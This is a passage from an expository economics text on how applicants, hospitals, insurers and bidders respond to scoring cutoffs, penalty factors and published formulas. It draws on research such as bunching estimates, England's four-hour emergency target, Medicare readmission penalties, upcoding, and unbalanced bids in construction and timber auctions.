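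| Rule | Honest scores of those who move | Total cost to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at 70 | 64 to 70 | 90 |
| Review at 50, approval at 70 | 48 to 50 and 66 to 70 | 50 |
| Chance rising from 60 to 80 | None | 0 |

The first two rules move the same number of proposals, but the second moves them shorter distances. If the funder split the award into n equal steps, the total loss would be 90 ÷ n, as long as the gap between steps was larger than the number of points an applicant would give up to climb one.

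Smoothing the cutoff over a 20-point slope stops working once approval is worth more than 20, because each point gained on the slope then earns more than it costs. If approval is worth 25, every applicant between 55 and 80 raises their score to 80, and the spike returns. The funder would need a slope more than 25 points wide to prevent this.

The sudden change comes from assuming that every point costs the same. Suppose instead that adding e points costs e² ÷ 6, so that each point costs more than the last. Applicants would still add up to 6 points to reach a fixed cutoff. On the slope, they would stop at 0.9 points, where any further increase would cost more than 0.3 a point. Nearly everyone in the range would then exaggerate by about the same small amount, which does little harm to the ranking.

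With smoothing, the funder rejects some good proposals and accepts some weaker ones. Of the 100 proposals between 60 and 80, an ungamed cutoff at 70 would approve the top 50, with an average score of 75. The slope also approves 50 on average, but their average score is 73.3. The real loss is smaller if the scores are noisy. When half the variation in scores is error, as in the example with 100 honest proposals, a 1.7-point difference in score means a difference of only about 0.8 in expected value.

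A funder that doesn't want to leave approval to chance could increase the size of the grant with the score, which gives applicants the same incentives. This suits work that can expand or shrink with its budget, but a clinical trial with half its funding may produce nothing useful. Lotteries near the funding line are another version of the same idea.

### Measuring bunching

Much of the research on bunching is about tax. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, uses the word "notch" for a point where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in the tax someone owes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used administrative records to study notches in Pakistan's income tax. People bunch on the low-tax side of a notch, which leaves a hole in the distribution on the high-tax side.

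To measure this, a researcher counts the cases in narrow bands along the scale and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the cutoff. The curve estimates how many cases would have been in those bands without the cutoff. In the funder's example, it predicts five proposals per point, so the researcher would find about 30 more than predicted at 70 and about 30 fewer across the scores just below it.

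The spike understates how strongly people want to cross the line, because some don't notice the line or can't adjust. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the 2013 version of the Pakistani study, gives a way to correct for this. Under an invented tax of 5% on incomes up to 100,000 and 10% on the whole of any larger income, someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 103,000 keeps only 92,700. Anyone earning between 100,000 and about 105,600 would keep more by earning exactly 100,000, so if everyone noticed the line and could adjust, nobody would be in that range.

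If the curve predicts 1,000 people there and the records show 600, 60% have failed to respond. Suppose the records also show 800 extra people at 100,000. If people elsewhere near the line are equally slow to respond, 2,000 people would have bunched without obstacles, and the 800 are the 40% who did. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching in Pakistan, even though most taxpayers in the ranges that no one should choose didn't respond. They concluded that notches cause large responses even when people are only modestly sensitive to tax rates, because the reward for crossing the line is large.

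A funder can't copy the correction directly. An analyst can tell from the tax schedule which incomes make no sense, but a funder doesn't know how hard it is for each applicant to gain an extra point, so it can't tell whether someone at 69 overlooked the cutoff or had no practical way to reach it. Even so, a small spike in the first year of a new rule may grow as applicants learn.

The estimate also depends on the curve being right. If assessors like round numbers, scores will pile up at 70 without any gaming. The funder could check for this in marks from a year when 70 had no special meaning. The curve is also unreliable if the cutoff has changed scores outside the omitted bands. If strong applicants have cut back from 85 to 75, or weak ones have stopped applying, the curve describes a pool that the cutoff has already altered.

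The spike looks the same whether applicants improved their projects or exaggerated them. To find out which happened, the funder needs evidence other than the score, such as what the projects that scored 70 later achieved.

### Fuel economy ratings and school tests

The American Gas Guzzler Tax adds to the price of new cars with poor fuel economy. Cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more are exempt. Below that the tax starts at $1,000, and it rises each time the rating falls below another cutoff, at 21.5, 20.5 and so on. Fuel economy labels create similar steps because they round to whole numbers, so a rating of 29.5 appears as 30 and 29.4 as 29.

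Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers respond to both sets of steps by adjusting ratings so that cars just qualify for the better treatment. If carmakers ignored the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 would be about equally common.

The tax savings bear little relation to the fuel saved. For a car driven 12,000 miles a year at its rated economy, raising the rating from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 2.4 gallons a year and spares the buyer $1,000 in tax. Raising it from 21.5 to 22.4 saves about 22 gallons a year but no tax. If the tax instead rose by $100 for each tenth of a mile per gallon below 22.5, the first change would save $100 in tax and the second $900. Some of the adjustments may save a little real fuel, but it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone.

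School accountability rules often count the pupils who reach a proficiency line. If the line is a mark of 60 and each hour of a teacher's help raises one pupil's mark by two points, ten spare hours can get ten pupils with marks of 58 or 59 to the line, or one pupil with a mark of 40. Time spent on a pupil who already has 80 adds nothing to the count. A teacher who tries to maximize the count will therefore neglect both the weakest and the strongest pupils.

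Chicago's results fit this prediction. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied the scores of fifth graders after test-based accountability was introduced, and of sixth graders after an earlier reform in 1996. Scores rose in the middle of the ability range. The least advantaged pupils did not score higher in maths or reading, and the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. Based on these scores, they suggest that the choice of proficiency standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. If so, a higher pass mark would shift attention to stronger pupils and leave the weakest even further from passing.

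Critics of England's school league tables said that schools likewise concentrated on pupils between a C and a D when the tables counted grades of C or better. If schools were scored on their average mark, every pupil's points would count equally, but teachers would still have a reason to spend more time on pupils who improve faster for the same work.

### England's four-hour target

Since 2004, emergency departments in England have had a target for the share of patients they admit, discharge or transfer within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% at first and 95% from November 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

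Hospitals faced two cutoffs: a four-hour limit for each patient and a weekly target of 95% of patients within that limit. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the weekly target owed about $300 for every late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. With 1,000 patients in a week, the 51st late patient would trigger fines for all 51, or $15,300, and the 52nd would add only $300. But managers and doctors told the researchers that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible under four hours, whatever the weekly total.

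English waiting times had a very large spike just before the four-hour target, while data from a major American hospital had no such spike. There were no systematic English records from before the target, so Gruber and colleagues used the bunching method. They grouped waits into ten-minute bands and fitted a curve to those outside the range from 180 to 400 minutes, choosing the upper limit so that the excess before four hours matched the shortfall after it. They estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected, and by an average of 59 minutes for those it moved from over four hours to under.

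It was harder to tell whether hospitals treated patients differently to achieve this. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of their departures to before the four-hour mark raises the admission rate there even if their treatment is unchanged. Suppose 300 patients would have left before four hours anyway, with an admission rate of 30%, and the target moves 100 others forward, with a rate of 50%. If treatment is unchanged, the combined rate is 35%. If the observed rate is 40%, the extra 5 points must come from decisions that the target changed.

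Using this method, Gruber and colleagues found that the target led doctors to order more tests, admit more patients and send fewer home. Admitting a patient stops the clock whether or not the patient needs a bed. The extra admissions used no significant hospital resources, and the researchers concluded that they were just placeholders to meet the target. These admissions still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

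Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, which is still large. Gruber and colleagues kept the figures of 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023. In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, puts the cost broadly in line with the £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life that the health service uses to decide which treatments to fund.

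The lives saved seem to be due to faster care rather than extra admissions. The target's effects on waits and on deaths both varied with the severity of patients' conditions but not with how crowded the wards were. Its effect on admissions varied with crowding but not with severity. According to a VoxEU column about the study, this is strong evidence, but the comparison is not causal.

False recording could explain some of the spike. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each waiting time, because the digits 0 to 9 should appear about equally often if nobody alters the records. They judged that fewer than 1% of the times were likely to be wrong. The test would miss staff who entered varied false times, but altering a time doesn't prevent a death. The researchers also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. Those hospitals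 could have avoided large penalties if the records had been easy to change.

The estimated fall in deaths depends on a stronger assumption, that the patients moved forward were typical of everyone who would have waited more than four hours. If doctors mostly hurried less ill patients through, some of the apparent benefit would reflect which patients they chose. The patients' ages and several other characteristics showed little sign of this, but doctors can see signs of illness that aren't in the records.

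When many people in a department were close to four hours, new arrivals who could expect to stay between three and four hours waited longer, which suggests that doctors turned to the patients about to breach the target instead. The researchers found no such effect on people with shorter expected stays. They estimated what would happen if the incentive disappeared but hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had added to meet the target, so their estimates don't measure the effect of the whole policy since 2004.

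### Regrouping between tiers

In the examples so far, people have tried to get a fixed case over the cutoff. When the evaluator scores groups, a proposer can also change who or what is in them. If an institute submits two equally large projects separately, with honest scores of 76 and 66, the funder will approve only the first. If the institute combines them into one proposal, which scores 71, the funder will approve both.

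American health insurers did this on a large scale in Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to cover people who are mostly over 65. The government rates each insurer's contract from one to five stars by taking a weighted average of many quality measures and rounding it to the nearest half star. Contracts with at least four stars earn bonus payments. Since 3.75 rounds up to 4, a contract averaging 3.75 gets the full bonus, while one averaging 3.74 gets none.

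One contract can cover many plans and hundreds of thousands of members. Under the original rules, an insurer could merge a contract with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the surviving contract kept its rating for the next round of bonuses. The insurer could choose which contract survived, so a small contract with four stars could absorb a much larger one with three and a half. If the bonus is worth $400 a year per member, moving 300,000 members earns the insurer $120 million a year without any change in their care. The rating would fall once the measures included the new members, but by then the insurer would have collected the bonus and might have another merger ready.

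Congress changed the rule in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018. For mergers approved from January 2019, the rating must reflect an average of the merging contracts, weighted by the number of members in each. The table shows two possible mergers between contract A, which averages 4.0, and contract B, which averages 3.4.

| Members in A | Members in B | Bonus under the old rule | Combined average | Bonus under the new rule |
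|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 | All members | 3.55 | No members |
| 300,000 | 100,000 | All members | 3.85 | All members |

In the first row, the merger now costs the insurer the bonus it already had for contract A. But in the second, the insurer still gains a bonus for 100,000 people whose plans did not earn one. Averaging works against mergers in which a small good contract absorbs a large poor one. It can't prevent an insurer from using up the spare margin of a contract that is comfortably above the line. If a contract of n members has an average of a, it can absorb up to

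n × (a − 3.75) ÷ (3.75 − b)

members from a contract with an average of b below 3.75. With 300,000 members and the averages in the table, that is about 214,000. The official method averages the individual quality measures before turning them into stars, so real cases are less tidy than this.

The averaging rule and the four-star cutoff still applied to the 2025 and 2026 ratings. Large contracts also carry a risk for the insurer, because it can lose the bonus for every member in a contract after one small drop in the rating. Humana, one of the largest insurers, had about 45% of its Medicare Advantage members in a single contract that fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5 in the 2025 ratings. The share of its members in contracts with at least four stars fell from 94% to about 25%, and in the 2026 ratings it was about 20%.

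The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2020 that the government replace the bonus. The government would score each insurer separately in each local market, so insurers would no longer benefit from regrouping contracts. Rewards would rise gradually with quality instead of jumping at four stars.

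## Penalty factors

A penalty factor can make an applicant's risk label matter more than anything else in the application. In the funder example, a medium-risk label cuts one proposal's score from 72 to 57.6. Raising its benefit mark from 80 to the maximum of 100 lifts the score only to 65.6, which still sends it to review, but persuading the funder to relabel the risk as low gets it approved.

At medium risk, a proposal needs a weighted sum of 87.5 to reach 70. This applicant would have to raise feasibility from 60 to 79 even with benefit at 100. At high risk, approval is impossible because a perfect sum of 100 becomes 50. The applicant can then only withdraw or try to get the risk label changed.

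The factor also reduces the reward for improving on the other criteria. Each point of benefit adds 0.5 to the score at low risk, 0.4 at medium risk and 0.25 at high risk. In the earlier model of effort, an applicant who cannot change a medium-risk label would therefore do 20% less work on every criterion. A better label adds the most points to the strongest proposals. Moving from medium to low risk adds 18 points to a proposal with a sum of 90, but only 6 to one with a sum of 30.

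A penalty factor works as intended when the applicant earns the new label by making the project safer. It becomes open to gaming when the label is easier to change than the risk. Someone has to judge whether a field trial is medium or low risk, usually from a description the applicant wrote.

### Multiplied, subtracted and capped penalties

The funder could penalize each unresolved safety problem by multiplying the score by 0.8 or by subtracting 14.4 points. Both methods deduct the same amount from this proposal's score for the first problem. If the funder subtracts points, it could also cap the total deduction at 30.

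| Safety problems | Multiplied | Subtracted | Subtracted, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 1 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 0 | 42.0 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 0 | 42.0 |

Applicants can offset any of these penalties with points earned elsewhere, as long as the sum they need doesn't exceed the maximum. With one safety problem, a proposal needs a sum of 87.5 to be approved under multiplication and 84.4 under subtraction. A factor below 0.7 or a deduction above 30 rules out approval. If the deduction is capped at 30, a proposal with a perfect sum can have any number of safety problems and still score 70.

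Once the score or the penalty reaches its limit, further problems don't lower the score. Under plain subtraction, this proposal's score reaches zero at the fifth problem, so the sixth has no effect. With the cap, the third problem lowers the score by only 1.2 points, and later ones have no effect. A multiplied score never reaches zero, but each problem lowers it by fewer points than the one before.

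In practice, the floor is often higher than zero. The funder rejects every proposal that scores below 50, and under all three rules this one falls below 50 at the second problem. The applicant then has no reason to avoid a third problem unless it can fix enough of them to bring the score back up to 50.

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, uses several kinds of penalty. *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes two. Long-term care hospitals that fail to report quality data can lose 2 percentage points of their annual payment increase. The quarter of hospitals that perform worst on conditions patients acquire during their stay lose 1% of their payments. Because this cutoff depends on how other hospitals perform, a hospital near it may escape the penalty just because another one got worse.

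### Splitting a project

An applicant can avoid a penalty based on project size by dividing the project. Suppose the funder applies a factor of 0.8 to any project that costs more than £1 million. A low-risk project costing £1.5 million, with a weighted sum of 80, scores 64 and goes to review. If the applicant submits it as two projects of £750,000, and each half earns the same marks as the whole, both score 80 and the funder approves both. The funder then pays for the whole project without the closer review it intended, and probably pays two sets of management costs.

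Environmental lawyers call this tactic salami slicing when a developer splits a scheme to keep each part below the size that requires an impact assessment. The funder could add related proposals together before applying the limit. It would then have to define "related", and applicants could ask a partner organisation to submit the second half.

### Paying the penalty as a price

An applicant can also accept the penalty. A medium-risk project with a weighted sum of 90 scores 72 and is approved, so the applicant has no reason to make it safer. This is the right result if the funder thinks medium risk makes a project worth a fifth less. But if the funder meant the factor as a warning, publishing it may have the opposite effect, because applicants can work out how much risk they can take and still be approved.

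Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested what happens when a fine replaces an unwritten expectation. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

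| Period | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it didn't fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that because the parents' contract didn't mention lateness, parents who were late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as parents tested the centres' reaction, and why it stayed high afterwards. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and no longer did once they were paying.

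Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Their follow-up with ten centres, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), again found that lateness rose under a 10-shekel fine and stayed high afterwards. This time they also had data on individual families, and lateness rose more among those who had often been late before the fine.

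The follow-up is helpful, but the same researchers ran it with the same small fine. Survey experiments by other researchers did not reproduce the result. People recruited online, who imagined themselves as the parents, said that a fine would make them late less often, and they went back to their original answers once it was removed. The surveys don't refute the original finding, because what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what parents did, but they make it risky to assume that small penalties generally backfire.

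### Turning away hard cases

When an evaluator penalises bad results, a proposer can avoid the penalty by taking on easier work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on death rates after heart bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill patients, each with a 15% risk. On average, 3.3 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the very ill patients, the death rate falls to 2% with no improvement in skill. If those ten patients each have a 30% risk of dying without the operation, refusing them causes 1.5 extra deaths on average, and none of these count against the surgeon.

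The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares the actual number of deaths with the number expected for the surgeon's patients. The expected number is 3.3 with the very ill patients and 1.8 without them, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1 in both cases and the surgeon gains nothing by refusing them.

Both states adjusted for risk, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the formula leaves out. If the formula predicts a 2% risk and the surgeon thinks the real risk is 10%, refusing that patient still improves the ratio.

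In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared Medicare patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. They studied everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. They found that the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. The report cards also improved the matching of patients with hospitals, as intended, but overall, treatment used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

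Risk adjustment also lets the surgeon improve the score by exaggerating how ill patients are. If the surgeon treats all 100 patients but records ten of the ordinary ones as very ill, the expected number of deaths rises from 3.3 to 4.6, and the same results look 28% better than expected.

### The dispute over hospital readmissions

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program combines a penalty factor with risk adjustment. Since October 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the program covers six conditions and procedures, including heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS will add sepsis in fiscal year 2030.

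The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2012) is

factor = 1 − (payments for excess readmissions ÷ payments for all discharges),

with a minimum of 0.97. To find the payments for excess readmissions, Medicare starts with each condition's ratio of actual to expected readmissions and subtracts the median ratio among similar hospitals. It multiplies the difference by the payment per patient and the number of patients, then adds up the conditions. It also applies a modifier that keeps total savings at the level of an earlier method. Similar hospitals are those with a comparable share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

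A hypothetical hospital receives $100 million a year, including $10 million for 1,000 heart failure patients. Medicare expects 200 of them to return, but 220 do, for a ratio of 1.1. If the median ratio is 1 and the modifier has no effect, the payments for excess readmissions come to 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million. That is 1% of the hospital's payments, so the factor is 0.99 and the hospital loses $1 million. The loss for each of the 20 excess readmissions is $50,000, five times what Medicare pays for treating a heart failure patient. The hospital therefore has a strong incentive to prevent a readmission, or to record it as something else.

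At 260 readmissions the factor reaches 0.97, and the 261st adds no further penalty. Few hospitals are near that point. *CMS*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported from preliminary data that 8.1% of hospitals would face a penalty of 1% or more in the 2026 fiscal year, and 21.8% would face none.

Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) used 8.9 million hospital stays to compare the period before the law with the first three years of penalties. For the three conditions first covered by the programme, the readmission rate fell from 22.14% to 20.65%.

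Much of this fall depends on what counts as a readmission. A hospital can keep a patient "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care even if the patient is in an ordinary ward with the same doctors. An observation stay doesn't count as a first stay or as a readmission. Sabbatini and colleagues recalculated the change with these stays included.

| Stays included | Change for targeted conditions | Change for other conditions |
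|---|---|---|
| Inpatient only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points |
| Inpatient and observation | −0.66 points | −0.76 points |

In the first row, the programme appears to have cut readmissions by about 0.35 points more than the general trend, but this advantage disappears in the second row. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) found in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge* that total returns to hospital rose for the targeted conditions when they also counted emergency visits and observation stays.

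The evidence is mostly against the idea that hospitals relabelled patients to escape the penalty. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission looked for such a shift and didn't find one. It also describes a study by Wright and colleagues, in which observation stays grew from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the targeted conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for others. If hospitals had been avoiding the penalty, growth should have been clearly faster for the targeted conditions. Other Medicare rules explain the growth better, because auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays and a later rule discouraged them. Individual hospitals may still have gamed the measure, but even if none did, nearly one in five returns for the targeted conditions went uncounted.

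Changes in diagnosis coding can also lower a hospital's ratio of actual to expected readmissions, even if just as many patients return. In January 2011 Medicare increased the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim. Patients with more recorded illnesses have a higher expected readmission rate. If the expected rate rises from 20% to 21% while 20% of patients actually return, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.95, which looks like an improvement of 5%. Sabbatini and colleagues report that several studies attribute between half and two thirds of the fall after the programme's announcement to coding changes. Their own calculation used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim to avoid this error, so the fall that they halved by counting observation stays was already corrected for coding.

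Some of the remaining fall might have happened without the programme. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* found that readmissions for heart attacks and heart failure also fell among people aged 40 to 64, whom the programme didn't target. In one of Sabbatini and colleagues' checks, hospitals exempt from the penalty improved more than those subject to it. The programme could have changed care for everyone, which would hide its effect in these comparisons, but there is little evidence that it did.

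The more serious worry is that the penalty increased deaths. The readmissions formula counts a patient who comes back but not one who dies at home, so a hospital could improve its factor by turning away someone who needed a bed. Rishi Wadhera and others reported in *JAMA* in 2018 that the programme was associated with more deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, found no evidence that it had increased deaths for any of the three conditions. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, found that deaths rose among white patients with heart failure but were stable for pneumonia.

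Researchers disagree partly about what would have happened without the penalty. Deaths after treatment for heart failure were already rising before 2010, so researchers have to decide how much of the later rise continued that trend. The penalty also applied to most hospitals at once, which leaves few good comparisons. The case for harm is therefore unproven, but it is hardest to dismiss for heart failure.

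### Diagnosis coding by private insurers

In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses bring in money directly, because the government pays insurers more for members with more serious recorded illnesses. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people, much as surgeons can improve their records by refusing to treat them. But if the basic payment is $12,000 a year and a diagnosis adds 0.3 to a member's multiplier, recording that diagnosis earns the insurer $3,600 a year, whether or not the member has the illness or is treated for it.

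Upcoding, or reporting diagnoses that patients don't have, is illegal. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) estimate that it costs more than $12 billion a year, despite about $100 million spent on audits in 2023. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission estimated in March 2025 that differences in coding would add about $40 billion to payments that year. That estimate also includes accurate diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare have no financial reason to record.

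The government cuts all Medicare Advantage risk scores by a fixed percentage to compensate for insurers that exaggerate their members' diagnoses. This corrects the total payment but underpays honest insurers and overpays the most aggressive ones. Auditors therefore need to identify which insurers exaggerate most, and a high rate of diagnoses isn't enough evidence because some insurers really do have sicker members.

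Chang and colleagues assume that each insurer weighs the extra payment against the cost of exaggerating, and that the cost depends on a deterrence parameter, λ. A low λ means that the insurer is more willing to exaggerate. In their simplest example, the insurer reports

reported rate = true rate + 1 ÷ (2λ).

Insurer A has a penalty factor λ of 10 and a true rate of 5%, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12%, so it reports 13.7%. A exaggerates by 5 percentage points, about three times as much as B, even though B reports the higher rate. An auditor who sees only the reported rates can't work out λ, because either insurer's diagnoses might all be genuine.

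The auditor can still rank the insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. For patients with a true rate of 5%, A would report 10% and B only 6.7%, so the auditor would audit A first. Chang and colleagues treat this as a causal question, with the insurer as the treatment and the reported diagnosis as the outcome, and compare the diagnoses that different insurers report for similar patients. In simulated data, their method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than choosing insurers at random, by size of payment or by how unusual their data looked. In real Medicare data, its rankings were correlated with the prevalence of for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. This evidence is weaker because nobody knew which insurers had actually exaggerated.

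A ranking also doesn't show the total amount of exaggeration, and the insurer at the bottom may still be cheating. The method attributes any remaining difference between insurers to gaming, so an insurer that is unusually good at finding real illnesses would look like an offender. It also assumes the patient characteristics used for the comparison are accurate. If those came from the insurers' own records, insurers that expected an audit would have a reason to alter them too.

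## Bidding against a published formula

Public buyers usually announce how they will compare bids, so a firm can work out how each change to its offer would affect its score before bidding. Here the buyer is the evaluator and the firms are the proposers. Public contracts leave detailed records, which economists have used to study how firms respond to a formula.

### Paying for quality at less than its value

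Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, studied auctions in which each firm offers both a quality and a price. The buyer announces a rule such as

S = w × quality − price,

and the firm with the highest score wins. Che found that if the buyer can commit to a rule, the best one rewards quality less than the buyer truly values it.

Suppose a point of quality is worth 60 to the buyer. A quality of q costs one firm q² ÷ 2 and its only rival q², and the buyer doesn't know which firm has the lower costs. Each firm offers the quality at which one more point would cost as much as it adds to the score. The lower-cost firm then raises its price until its score just beats the best its rival could offer without making a loss.

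| | Weight of 60 | Weight of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's quality | 60 | 40 |
| Winner's cost | 1,800 | 800 |
| Rival's best score | 900 | 400 |
| Winner's price | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| Winner's profit | 900 | 400 |
| Buyer's gain | 900 | 1,200 |

With the lower weight, the winner delivers less than the efficient quality, and the total gain falls from 1,800 to 1,600. But the winner's profit comes from its cost advantage, which matters less when both firms offer less quality. That profit falls by 500, so the buyer ends up 300 better off. A weight of 30 would be too low, since the buyer's gain would drop to 1,125. If both firms had the same costs, the winner would have no such profit, and the best weight would be the true value of 60.

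In the earlier model of effort, the ideal weights were the true values because the funder also cared about the applicant's costs. Che's buyer cares only about what it gets and what it pays. Like Frankel and Kartik's evaluator, it must also stick to its rule, even though raising the winner's quality from 40 to 60 would cost 1,000 and be worth 1,200.

Some American highway agencies use a similar rule, called A+B bidding. Each contractor bids a price and a number of days. The agency multiplies the days by a daily "road user cost", which represents the disruption to traffic, and adds the result to the price. The lowest total wins. *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding* (2015) finds that agencies may be justified in setting this daily cost below the true cost of the disruption.

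The paper also recommends setting both the daily bonus for finishing early and the daily penalty for finishing late equal to the road user cost. Suppose the road user cost is $10,000 a day but the penalty is only $4,000. A contractor that bids ten fewer days than it needs improves its total by $100,000 and later pays $40,000 in penalties. Che's result depends on the winner delivering the quality it offered, but here the contractor can profit by not doing so.

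A scoring rule that underweights quality still gives bidders some credit for it. In *Properties of scoring auctions* (2008), Asker and Cantillon showed that scoring auctions do better than several common alternatives, including choosing the lowest-priced bid that meets a minimum quality. In *Procurement when price and quality matter* (2010), they found that scoring auctions also do better than bargaining.

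### Unbalanced bids

A buyer of construction work often doesn't know exactly how much of each material the job will need, so it publishes an estimated quantity for every item and asks firms for a price per unit. The firm with the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the buyer pays for the quantities actually used. Economists call this a scaling auction.

Suppose a contract has two items, each estimated at 100 units. A bidder that has inspected the site expects to use 150 units of the first and 50 of the second. The next table shows three bids with the same score, and what the buyer would pay for each if the bidder were right and if the two quantities were reversed.

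| Unit prices | Score | Payment for 150 and 50 units | Payment for 50 and 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 15 and 5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 19 and 1 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 1,100 |

Raising either unit price by 1 adds 100 to the score, but the bidder expects the increase to add 150 to the payment on the first item and only 50 on the second. So the bidder moves as much of its bid as it can onto the first item. *Bidding a la Hicks*, a post on the theory of these auctions, says the scoring weights act like prices, and the bidder raises its bid on the items that bring in the most revenue per point of score. Contractors call the result an unbalanced bid, and economists call it skewing.

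If every unit costs the bidder 10, prices of 19 and 1 bring an expected profit of 900. But a rival that has made the same inspection can undercut these prices and still make money. If enough firms know the true quantities, competition could push the prices down to 13 and 1. The score would then be 1,400 and the payment 2,000. The bidder would make no profit, because the payment would only cover the cost of the work, even though the score would understate what the buyer pays by 600.

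Skewing can still give the contract to the wrong firm. Suppose a rival can do the work for 9 a unit but believes the official estimates. The lowest it can bid is 9 for each item, which scores 1,800. The informed firm can win by bidding 16 and 1, which scores 1,700. The buyer then pays 2,450 for work the rival would have done for 1,800.

Risk also limits skewing. If the bidder at 19 and 1 has the quantities the wrong way round, it loses 900. Suppose its prices are 10 + d and 10 − d. Its expected profit is 100 × d, and under a standard model of risk aversion the uncertainty is as bad for it as a certain loss of r × σ² × d². Here r is its dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of each quantity, with the two quantities varying independently. The best d is

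50 ÷ (r × σ²).

If r is 0.016 and the standard deviation is 25 units, d is 5 and the bidder prices the two items at 15 and 5. If the standard deviation is 15, the bidder would prefer a d of about 14, but that would make the second price negative, so the bidder sets it to zero.

### Timber in Oregon and Washington

The US Forest Service sold timber the same way, except that firms were paying for it and the highest total won. A bidder therefore wanted a high price on the species that the Forest Service had overestimated. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) gives the example of a tract officially half Douglas fir and half western hemlock. A bid of $100 for each species averages $100 on the official estimate, and so does a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. A firm that believes the tract is 60% fir expects to pay an average of $100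 under the first bid and $90 under the second.

A study compared bids with the timber that loggers later removed in 697 open auctions held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990, each with two main species. The winner had skewed its bid in the profitable direction in 58% of the sales. That is not far above the 50% expected by chance, partly because there was often little to exploit. In 55% of sales, the Forest Service's estimate of each species' share was within five percentage points of the actual share. The more the Forest Service had overestimated a species, the more the winning bid was skewed toward it, which suggests that firms had learned something from their own surveys.

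On average, the Forest Service collected about 9% less than the winning bid. About three quarters of the gap came from firms cutting less timber than the Forest Service had estimated. Skewing accounts for the rest, about $9,300 a sale, or 2% of the average bid.

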